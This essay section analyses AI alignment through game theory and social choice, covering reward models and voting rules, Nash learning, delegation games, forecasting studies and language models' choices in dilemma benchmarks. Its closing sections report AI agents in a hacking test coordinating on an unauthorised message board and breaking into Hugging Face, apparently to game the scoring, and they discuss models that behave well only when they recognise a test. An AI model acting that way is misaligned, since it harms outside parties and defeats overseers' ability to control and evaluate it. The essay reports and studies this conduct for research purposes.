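A widely used AI system would have to serve billions of people and millions of groups whose values conflict. A critic may ask whether any game-theoretic model covers that many parties, and whether all the parties could reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, in which no change would help somebody without hurting somebody else.

Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement when people disagree. An AI that gave one person everything she wanted and ignored everybody else could satisfy it, because any change would make her worse off. The prisoner's dilemma shows that players can end up with an inefficient outcome, but even if they avoid this, someone has to choose between efficient outcomes that favour different people.

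*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates two problems that are both called "alignment". Direct alignment means a system pursues the goals of whoever operates it. Social alignment means it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a man builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data because he wants it to be fair. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, a social network's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator intended, but also makes politics more polarised. The operator sees this and carries on, so the system is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

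### Three rules for one kidney

Suppose that hospitals ask an AI adviser who should get the next donated kidney. It could recommend the youngest patient (A), the sickest (B) or the one who has waited longest (C). The public consists of three groups of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A (youngest) | B (sickest) | C (longest wait) |
| Group 2 | B (sickest) | C (longest wait) | A (youngest) |
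| Group 3 | C (longest wait) | A (youngest) | B (sickest) |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each time a majority of two to one. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, call this a Condorcet cycle.

The usual way of training language models on human feedback can't represent such a cycle. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. To match the majority here, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

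The reward model will still produce scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average share of support against the alternatives. Each kidney rule has 67% support against one rival and 33% against the other, so all three tie at 50%.

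Now suppose group 1 makes up 34% of the public and the others 33% each. A's average rises to 50.5%, B stays at 50% and C falls to 49.5%. A system trained hard enough to maximise the score would always recommend A, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

The Borda count also depends on which answers the developers compare. Suppose that only A and B are available, and 60% of people prefer A. Then the developers add a clumsier wording of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A still has 60% support against either version, so its average is 60%. B has 40% against A and 100% against the clumsier version, for an average of 70%, so B now gets the higher score even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

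Halpern and colleagues think this weakness matters for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction works if people's preferences differ little between similar answers, but someone still has to define what counts as similar.

### A game between two answers

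Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a game. Two copies of an AI system each choose an answer to the same question. A preference model, trained on people's comparisons, estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to the other, and that chance is the payoff. For the three equal groups, the first copy's payoffs are:

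| | Other copy answers A | Other copy answers B | Other copy answers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Answer B | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Answer C | 67% | 33% | 50% |

This game works like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger answer in each pair wins only 67% of the time. If a copy always gives the same answer, one of the other answers will usually beat it, so the only equilibrium is for each copy to choose A, B or C with equal probability. This mix wins half the time against any answer. Against A, for example, it ties when it draws A (counted as half a win), wins 33% of the time when it draws B, and wins 67% of the time when it draws C, which averages to 50%.

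The mix is also less sensitive to small changes than the choice with the highest score. If group 1 grows to 34%, the equilibrium becomes 34% A, 32% B and 34% C, whereas the score-maximising system switches entirely to A. Munos and colleagues make the same point with a similar population of three types of people. Their experiments are less relevant to moral disputes because they trained systems to summarise texts and used another language model to judge the summaries.

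Cai and colleagues explain that this approach redefines an aligned system as one that no rival can beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than one that maximises some hidden measure of what people want. They also describe a measure of how far a system falls short, called the duality gap, which is the best win rate any rival can achieve against the system minus the system's own lowest win rate against any rival. If the adviser always recommends A, a rival that recommends C wins 67% of the time and the adviser wins 33%, so the gap is a third. The gap for the even mix is zero.

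The guarantee of winning at least half the time requires that training reach the equilibrium and that the preference model represent the public accurately. Even then, it does not hold exactly in practice, because developers penalise a system for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

This partly answers the objection that games have too few parties, because the preference model can draw on a million people as easily as on three groups. But the game still has only two players, both copies of the AI system. People appear only as percentages in the game's payoff table, so they cannot bargain, form alliances or refuse to take part.

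### Whether a random mix settles a moral dispute

Many people accept a lottery as fair when claims are equal, and the mix in the kidney example gives each group its favourite rule a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues say that in a cycle "the target itself records the unresolved disagreement", which a single winning answer would hide.

But recording a disagreement does not resolve it. Nobody in the example believes the right rule for allocating kidneys changes from one patient to the next, yet two hospitals with identical patients could receive opposite advice, and the patient who lost would reasonably ask why. The mix is unbeatable only before the draw, because once the adviser has recommended A, two-thirds of the public would rather it had recommended C. Randomness does less harm when variety is welcome, as when thousands of people ask for a story idea.

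The method also mixes answers only when the majority has no clear favourite. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one answer beats every other one-to-one, the Nash solution always picks it. In the kidney example, a fourth rule that beat all three in the cycle would therefore be chosen every time. Likewise, if 51% of people prefer one answer to the only alternative, the system always gives that answer and the other 49% never get theirs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for alignment in proportion to the population, which would leave the minority some influence.

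Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose that 60% of people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins with 60% of the vote, and both Nash learning and the Borda count would choose it. But the average value of A is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for B.

No method can fix this using only one comparison from each person, because a different population could have given the same votes. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and others that, among methods with this limit, Nash learning still has close to the smallest possible worst-case loss of average value. The standard reward method can do considerably worse. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person reveal enough to optimise any measure of social welfare the designer chooses. The designer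 must still choose a measure and assume that a value of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another.

### When groups misreport what they want

So far everyone has answered honestly. People who know that their answers will shape a powerful system have a reason not to.

Suppose a developer asks three equal groups how blunt an AI should be about controversial subjects, on a scale from 0 to 10. The groups want 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to its own ideal. If all three report honestly and the developer averages their answers, the result is 5. But if the third group reports 10, the average rises to about 5.7, which that group prefers. The first group can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average back to 5.

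The exaggerations cancel there only because the groups are evenly spaced. If they wanted 4, 5 and 9, honest reports would average 6, but in equilibrium the groups would again report 0, 5 and 10, which average 5. In both cases the developer sees the same reports and concludes that the public is more divided than it is.

If the developer uses the median, the middle report, a group gains nothing by exaggerating. With reports of 2, 5 and 8, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the third group reports 10. That group can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves the result further from 8. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for every group.

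The median also has drawbacks. If two groups want 2 and the third wants 8, the result is 2, however strongly the third group feels. Someone has to verify who is reporting, because a group can shift the result by registering as two. If the groups want 2, 5 and 8, the third can raise the median from 5 to 6.5 this way.

The median also works only if the options lie along a line, and the kidney rules don't. This matters because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule uses no chance, can select any of three or more options and lets people rank them in any order, then either one person decides everything or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

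Randomising the recommendations doesn't by itself remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Suppose that group 1 values the kidney rules A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0. If everyone is honest, Nash learning recommends each rule a third of the time, which is worth 6 to group 1 on average. If group 1 instead claims that B is its favourite, B beats both rivals with the support of groups 1 and 2. The adviser then always recommends B, which is worth 8 to group 1 but is group 3's last choice. Scattered individuals would find this hard to organise, but a company or a political campaign might not.

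Picking a person at random and following their first choice does make honesty safe, because a false report could hurt the person who made it but never help them. With the three equal groups, this method produces the same even mix as Nash learning. But if 1% of people want an AI to help them build a weapon, the AI would help 1% of the time, and one such draw could cause a catastrophe.

Cai and colleagues treat conflicting preferences as partly a problem of mechanism design. They cite recent work on rules that reward truthful reports and on how several parties compete to influence one model.

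### When each person has their own agent

Another approach gives each person an AI that acts for them and lets the AIs deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this arrangement. Each person (the principal) delegates a task to one AI (the agent), and only the agents make moves.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Each car maximises a score for speed and comfort that differs from what its passenger wants. The first car's figures come first:

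| Routes chosen | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First takes the autobahn, second the beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First takes the beachfront, second the autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Taking the autobahn is each car's dominant strategy, so both take it and the passengers get 2 and 3. The first passenger would have preferred the beachfront. If her car pursued her payoffs instead of its own score, it would take that route while the other car stayed on the autobahn, and both passengers would be better off, with payoffs of 4 and 6.

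Principals can do badly even when their agents are loyal. Suppose that two agents are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 100, where each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. Perfectly loyal agents both defect, so each principal gets 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's aims and acts on them flawlessly, the only equilibrium can leave the principals close to the worst result in the game.

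"Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games" separates control, which concerns whether an agent serves its own principal (the person it acts for), from cooperation, which concerns whether the agents work well together. Either can fail because of aims or ability. In a control failure, a self-driving car might choose the wrong road because it gives speed too much weight or because it can't calculate the best route. In a cooperation failure, two cars might block each other because their goals are incompatible or because they can't communicate. Testing one assistant with one user will reveal only failures of control.

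The model describes many parties better than the preference game does, but it assumes that every person has someone acting for them. This leaves out a pedestrian on the beachfront road, who has no car and therefore no payoff. Sourbut and colleagues also measure success by the average of the principals' payoffs, so anyone judging the result again faces the question of how to weigh one person against another.

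### What the pluralist critics want instead

Cai and colleagues say the game-theoretic framework is "looser" in some areas than in others. Methods that learn from preferences have the strongest guarantees, while work on social interaction, simulation and long-term change has weaker ones. They also warn that games may simplify moral, cultural and institutional factors, which are the areas that most concern the critics.

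*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as the starting point. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and may revise them when they hear a better argument. Some of their values may also have no common scale. If so, a single number misrepresents even one person's values, before anyone tries to combine the values of many people.

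In the kidney example, if slightly more than half of group 3 came to agree with group 1, A would beat both rivals, and the adviser would always recommend it instead of doing so a third of the time. The preference game gives the same result whether those people heard a good argument or the AI manipulated them. A modeller could add persuasion as a move, but would need a standard outside the payoffs to decide which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

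Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the norms it should follow, and that those norms suit its role, such as the norms for a good assistant. This approach suits a tutor or a tax adviser, whose users mostly agree on what the job is. In the kidney example, the negotiators would still have the same three rankings. If hospitals keep using rule A until everyone agrees to replace it, group 1 has little reason to agree to anything else. The outcome of a negotiation therefore depends on what happens if it fails, and somebody has to decide that beforehand.

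Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that much thinking about alignment is based on the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values. They doubt that more discussion would bring people together, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. They replace the question of how to align AI with human values with "How can we live together?" They answer that societies hold together through courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise, which people can accept without sharing one another's beliefs. For example, a litigant may obey a ruling she thinks is wrong because she accepts the court's procedure.

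Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should know much more about the setting they operate in and keep learning from approval and disapproval, that communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, and that many overlapping authorities should share control. This works well for disputes in which each community can go its own way, such as whether a town's AI should be blunt or polite. It works less well for a shared pool of kidneys, because two regions that follow different rules still compete for the same organs. Leibo and colleagues recognise that communities make claims on outsiders, and they rely on institutions to manage those conflicts, but the institutions would still need a rule for allocating the kidneys.

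Their own argument also uses concepts from game theory. They worry that AI safety measures may never start if each party waits for the others, and that some parties will benefit without contributing. Both are collective action problems like the one Ada and Ben faced. However, they reject the idea that a better calculation could end the disagreement.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economics of principals and agents to treat alignment as a political problem. He argues that misalignment can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because people lack information about what it does, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. In predictive policing, for example, software trained on biased arrest records sends the police back to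 the same neighbourhoods, whose residents are the most affected and have the least power to correct the system. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this. He expects these problems to grow as systems become more general and reach more people, which would make them worst for a superintelligence.

Leaving people out of the data can change which rule the adviser recommends. If the kidney survey misses group 3, everyone who remains prefers B to C, so the adviser never recommends rule C, which it would otherwise have recommended a third of the time. No rival can beat this result in the preference game either, because the game counts only the people in its data. LaCroix therefore wants institutions through which affected communities can contest how a system works after it is built. In the kidney case, that might mean a right of appeal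 for patients the adviser passed over and a way for patients' groups to reopen the choice of rule.

Such institutions might fail against a system that can manipulate or ignore them. Leibo and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that people should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attack. But that depends on keeping several centres of power outside the AI's control.

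### Replies from social choice theory

Social choice theorists accept some of this criticism. Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, argues that social choice is the right theory for deciding what to do when the people who rate an AI's answers disagree. In the position paper he describes, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the questions for the theory include which people should give feedback and what kind of feedback developers should collect, both of which are close to the critics' own questions.

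The best reply to the critics is that a company can't train one model on the judgements of people who disagree without combining those judgements somehow. Halpern and colleagues' analysis shows that such a company has probably used something like a Borda count without choosing to. If developers state the rule they use, people can object to it. The critics' institutions need a rule too, since a council of stakeholders that fails to agree needs some way to decide.

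The theory also doesn't require one answer for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models, each representing a different outlook. Such a system could show a user a range of answers, draft a statement that people with different views might accept, or follow the outlook that the user prefers. They add that an AI tailored to each person may reinforce what that person already believes, so designers may need to limit the tailoring. Tailoring also can't help when one decision binds everyone, as in the kidney example.

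Korinek and Balwit think that a complete ranking of outcomes for society is unattainable but a partial one is possible, and that in practice AI systems should follow the partial one. For instance, all three groups might agree that throwing the kidney away is worse than allocating it by any of the rules. The adviser would then have firm instructions on that point and would leave the choice between A, B and C to people.

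Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a reward model can rank one answer above another even when everyone consulted prefers the second. This can happen because the model scores every answer with the same few parameters, and values that fit most comparisons well may get a unanimous one wrong. A developer would therefore have to check separately that the system's rankings match the preferences everyone shares.

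Social choice theory is weakest on the question of whose preferences should count. It can show how much the result depends on including a particular group, and it can compare voting rules once somebody has listed the voters. But a vote can't settle who belongs on that list, because the vote would need its own list of voters. Children, future generations and people in countries where the developer has no customers will all be affected by a superintelligence's decisions, and most of them will never rate the answers used to train it.

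## Game predictions compared with the behaviour of people and language models

The models in the earlier sections assume that players choose as game theory prescribes. Ada stays home because she works out what Ben will do, and Sornwanee's third debater lies because it has calculated the payoff. Laboratory experiments have long cast doubt on this assumption for people. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) cites a 1962 review of such experiments, which concluded that game theory would not predict human behaviour, especially when players lacked information about the payoffs. In a 1999 experiment in which players drew on a shared resource, even students with experience of game theory did not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicted.

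In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs. Anyone forecasting a strike, a war or the behaviour of rival AI developers also has to work out what the parties want. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested how well game theorists do this.

### Game theorists, students and role-players

Green describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, that wanted to know how its competitors would behave in a new wholesale market. Its executives played the competitors' managers in a series of trading simulations. The simulations turned out to be right, but the executives ignored them because the results contradicted their beliefs about the market. They turned instead to game theory, which a manager later called "no help at all".

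Green tested forecasters on six real conflicts. Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government, American football players and team owners fought over revenue, and nurses went on strike over a pay offer. An appliance maker wanted to sell through supermarkets, managers at a steel company disagreed about buying new plants, and a drug company's board had interests that clashed with its customers' interests. Forecasters read a description of each conflict and picked from a list the decision they thought the parties had made.

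Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent 99 forecasts, spending about 40 minutes on each conflict. Another 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts by reading the material and using their own judgement. A further 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups, with each person playing one role. Each group's decision counted as its forecast, which gave 158 forecasts.

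The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Picking an option at random would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came from the drug company case. They were right about it 84% of the time, their best result on any of the conflicts, compared with 76% for the role-players. It was also the only case without strategic interaction, because the customers were not represented and the directors had nobody to negotiate with. On the other five conflicts, the game theorists averaged 28% and the unaided judges 27%.

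In a follow-up, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped the drug company and added three conflicts: an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute in which Syria's new dam reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq. The combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts, were:

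| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players and owners | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
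| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists' figures for individual conflicts are uncertain because they rest on few forecasts, seven for the 0% and eight for the 75%. But the role-players did better in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. The role-players' most common forecast was right in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' in three.

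These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 audience members what they expected. The median guess was that game theorists would be right half the time and student role-players 40% of the time.

Scoring forecasts as right or wrong may be unfair to the game theorists. In the football dispute, 88% correctly predicted a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, so only about a third of those who predicted a strike got credit. Green therefore had five people rate how useful each possible forecast would have been, from 0 to 10. The game theorists' forecasts averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for random choices, while the role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6.

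### The replies to Green

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several replies alongside the 2002 paper, and the most damaging objection is that the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green had asked them how they reached each forecast, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The answers averaged 2.6 for showing knowledge of game theory and 2.2 for applying it. The 33 forecasts whose explanations showed the most knowledge were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

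In his defence, Green said he had defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the co-author of the race model) agreed in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) that a real client would face the same problem, because the client relies on the expert to match the theory to the case. By 2005 Green had partly conceded the point, because he found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. A critic could therefore plausibly say that he had tested the game theorists' knowledge but not the theory.

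The studies are therefore better evidence about experts than about game-theoretic models. They still matter for alignment, because many public claims that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma come from people who know game theory and spend a few minutes applying it to the news. Green tested predictions made in a similar way and found them no more accurate than students' guesses.

Other commentators doubted that the conflicts suited the theory, as had some of the game theorists who declined to take part. Six of those thought game theory inappropriate for these problems, and eight said their own speciality didn't fit. Green chose the three later conflicts to meet this objection, looking for types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier five conflicts to 39% on the new three, but on those three unaided students got 33% and role-players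 63%.

Green accepts that eight conflicts are too few to rule out that game theorists would do better with some other type of conflict. The economists Erev, Roth and colleagues have made a related point about experiments in general, that one well-chosen example can show that people don't always reach equilibrium quickly but is a poor way to find out how closely a theory approximates what people do.

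*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the exchange, reports that another commentator, Bolton, argued that role-playing depends on game theory. Someone who designs a role-play has to decide who the players are and what they can do, which are also the first two steps in setting up any game. Green's material specified both but left the students to work out what their characters wanted and how they would respond to one another, so nobody had to express a nurse's anger as a numerical payoff. If that explains the students' success, the weak part of game-theoretic forecasting is probably the payoffs and the reasoning, not the list of players.

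Armstrong defended the study, but he was not a neutral judge. His earlier research supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts, and before the reviews came in he had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers reasonably. After seeing the results, he also proposed dropping the drug company case, although he had argued a year earlier that role-playing suits conflicts in which people interact. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that none of their concerns threatened the conclusion. Armstrong suggested that the best way to settle the matter would be for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

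### Practical experience did little better

Rostcheck and Scheibling would expect people with long experience of conflict to beat both the game theorists and the students. Green (2003) tested this with 41 conflict experts in a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. About one in three of their forecasts was right when they relied on their own judgement, the same as for the game theorists, but 45% were right when they compared each case with similar past conflicts in a structured way.

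The experts did better only when a formal method made them use the cases they remembered. This is some evidence against the view that practitioners succeed because they recognise the kind of trouble they face. However, the test may understate what a parole officer can do, because forecasting a stranger's dispute from a written description is different from handling one's own client.

The blog post reports a review by Bolger and Wright that helps to explain these results. Of 20 studies of expert judgement, six found good performance, nine found poor performance and five were unclear. The successes included weather forecasting, bridge and horse racing. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well when the task falls within their professional experience and when good judgement in that field can be learned. A weather forecaster, for example, can learn from finding out the next day whether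 she was right.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built a formal model of bargaining, something Green's game theorists apparently did not do. Specialists on a dispute estimate what each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. The model uses these estimates to calculate how the parties' positions will shift during bargaining and where they will end up.

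A much simplified example shows how such a model uses these estimates. A union wants a minimum wage of £15, a ministry wants £12 and employers want £10. The union has an influence of 40 and cares fully about the issue, so its weight is 40. The ministry has an influence of 60 but cares half as much, so its weight is 30. The employers' weight is 20. The forecast is the wage with no more than half of the total weight on either side, which is £12. If the specialists had put the union's influence at 55, the union would have had more than half of the total weight, and the forecast would have been £15.

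The specialists may therefore contribute more to a correct forecast than the model does. A fair test compares the model's forecasts with the specialists' own. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) says that certain models have passed this test by outperforming experts' judgements, and that they also beat rival models.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, suggested that Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting record came from work for governments and businesses, which outsiders can't easily examine. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita replied that peer-reviewed publications contain hundreds of forecasts made before the events. He also quoted the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Bueno de Mesquita had "demonstrated the power of using game theory" to predict political and legal outcomes.

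Arrow's praise isn't a test, but hundreds of published forecasts would be much better evidence than Green's eight conflicts, provided that they include the failures and that somebody independent decided which ones came true. Deciding that can be hard. In three of the eight conflicts, most of Green's five raters thought that none of the possible forecasts fully matched the outcome.

If the record holds up, it supports using game theory for disputes like the one between the United States and China, where specialists can say roughly what each ministry and company wants. It offers much less support for the conflict game between humanity and an AGI, because no specialist could supply the estimates for the AI.

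### Language models in 1,535 dilemmas

Researchers can observe language models' choices in a game as many times as they like. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a public catalogue of AI risks using the structures of six two-player games. In one scenario, a prisoner's dilemma told without numbers, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

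Each model played both sides, without communicating. Cobben and colleagues counted how often it chose the actions with the highest total payoff for the two players. The average was 61%, with large differences between games and between models:

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Highest model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% |
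| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | 317 | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% |
| Coordination (the players only need to match) | 180 | 80% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 92% | Qwen3 30B, 50% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 68% | GPT-5 Nano, 23% |

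In the remaining 28 scenarios the players' interests didn't conflict, and the models nearly always chose well. Their choices were fairly stable when Cobben and colleagues repeated part of the test. When different models played each other, the results were 6 points lower on average, mostly at the expense of the more cooperative models.

The models' choices depended on how Cobben and colleagues presented the games. When the stories included explicit payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and the share of socially best choices fell by 10.6 points. Some models changed by 15 to 30 points and others hardly at all. When given only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

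Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, but Claude Opus 4.5 almost never defected in these stories. The difference in framing helps to reconcile these seemingly conflicting results. Models are more likely to give the textbook game theory answer to a bare game than to a story about drones that might kill the wrong people, which raises other considerations.

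### Payoffs, imitation or wording

If language models maximise payoffs, the game theorists' results should apply to them. If they imitate people, Rostcheck and Scheibling have a better case for involving therapists. If their choices depend on how a prompt is worded, game theorists and therapists will both have trouble predicting those choices, though whoever writes the prompt will have a good deal of control over them.

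Payoff maximisation explains behaviour well in the bare games but less well in the stories. A player who cares only about its own payoff never has a reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it may have one in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern, cooperating 18% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperates more in the prisoner's dilemma (98%) than in the stag hunt (70%), as does GPT-5.2 (59% and 31%). Llama 3.3 70B cooperates 84% of the time in both.

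A defender can say that Claude isn't in a prisoner's dilemma because its real payoffs include the other side's welfare. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why a model that cares about the other side would cooperate less in the stag hunt, where cooperating also benefits the model.

Cobben and colleagues tested five arrangements for improving the behaviour of six models, describing each one in added text. Game theory clearly predicts how two of them should work in the prisoner's dilemma. A binding contract to cooperate should succeed, because it removes the option of defecting. A mediator who only recommends an action should fail, because defection is still the dominant strategy.

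Across all the games, contracts raised the share of socially best choices by only 3 percentage points, while the mediator raised it by 31, to about 93%. To reach 93%, the models must have cooperated in most of the prisoner's dilemmas. They apparently took the mediator's advice even when ignoring it would have given them a higher payoff, which looks more like following instructions than maximising payoffs.

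Contracts did badly partly because they raised crashes in chicken from 6% to 38%. An exchange of messages raised them to 26%. When each player read in the added text that the other would swerve, the models often drove straight on. Ada and Ben would have the same trouble at their narrow bridge if a stranger told each of them that the other had agreed to wait. Driving on is the best response to someone who will swerve, so the models did reason about payoffs, but they failed to consider that the other player might have received the same information.

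The case for imitation is harder to judge, because Cobben and colleagues did not have people play the same games. The models did resemble people in one respect. In the coordination games they tended to choose whichever option came first on the list, much as Schelling's strangers both say 1. Their success fell by 10.5 points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order.

But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because the models learned from much the same human writing, yet one cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and another in 2%. The difference must come largely from what each company did with its model, so a mediator's experience with Claude might be useless with Grok.

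Results from repeated games are also mixed. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but after a partner defected once, it defected in every later round, as Skyrms's Trigger does. In the battle of the sexes, it failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

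Cobben and colleagues also read the reasoning that four models wrote out before choosing. Talk of maximising one's own payoff was more common before worse outcomes, and talk of everyone's welfare was more common before better ones. The reasoning may drive the choice, or the more cooperative models may just write in a more public-spirited way.

### The Hugging Face incident

A benchmark fixes the players and their options in advance. An incident in July 2026 showed what can happen when they are not fixed. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages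 and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

A modeller who had described this test as a game beforehand would probably have included one agent and one set of tasks, and left out the board, the other agents and Hugging Face itself. This case closely fits the critics' complaint that games fix the rules too early.

Even in hindsight, the number of players would have been hard to determine. About 500 agents did not join in, so the group was not a single player, but the 700 that shared information and attacked the same target were not acting independently either. Salib and Goldstein thought that many copies of one AI might act as a single player if they shared goals and could coordinate, and here the agents created their own means of coordination.

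The agents METR studied seem to have attacked the test mainly to learn how it scored answers, not to steal the answers. This looks like the behaviour of a payoff maximiser whose payoff is the score, but stealing the answers might have been more direct for an agent that wanted only points. The test also called for hacking, so the agents may have continued doing what the task asked, but outside its limits. One incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote.

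### What current models can show about a superintelligence

Existing AI systems are far weaker than a superintelligence, but their behaviour can still refute general claims. The message board is evidence against the claim that agents kept apart will stay apart. Claude and Grok also behave differently, which is evidence against the claim that training on human culture makes AI systems behave alike.

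Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cooperates. GPT-4o cooperated in 79% of the prisoner's dilemmas, the later GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 59%. Developers have since released stronger models, and researchers cannot predict from these figures how often those models would cooperate.

In these scenarios, the model also chooses on someone else's behalf. When Claude recommends limits on autonomous weapons, it is choosing for a fictional minister and loses nothing if the rival cheats. The results are useful evidence of what advice an AI would give a government in a race, but they are little help in predicting what an AI would do if its own shutdown were at stake, as it is in the off-switch and conflict games.

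A player may also behave differently when it knows it is being watched. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the players' written reasoning for signs that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and it found such signs in 0.34% of cases. This is reassuring about today's models if they write down what they notice. A superintelligence with aims of its own could recognise a test and behave well without writing anything about it.

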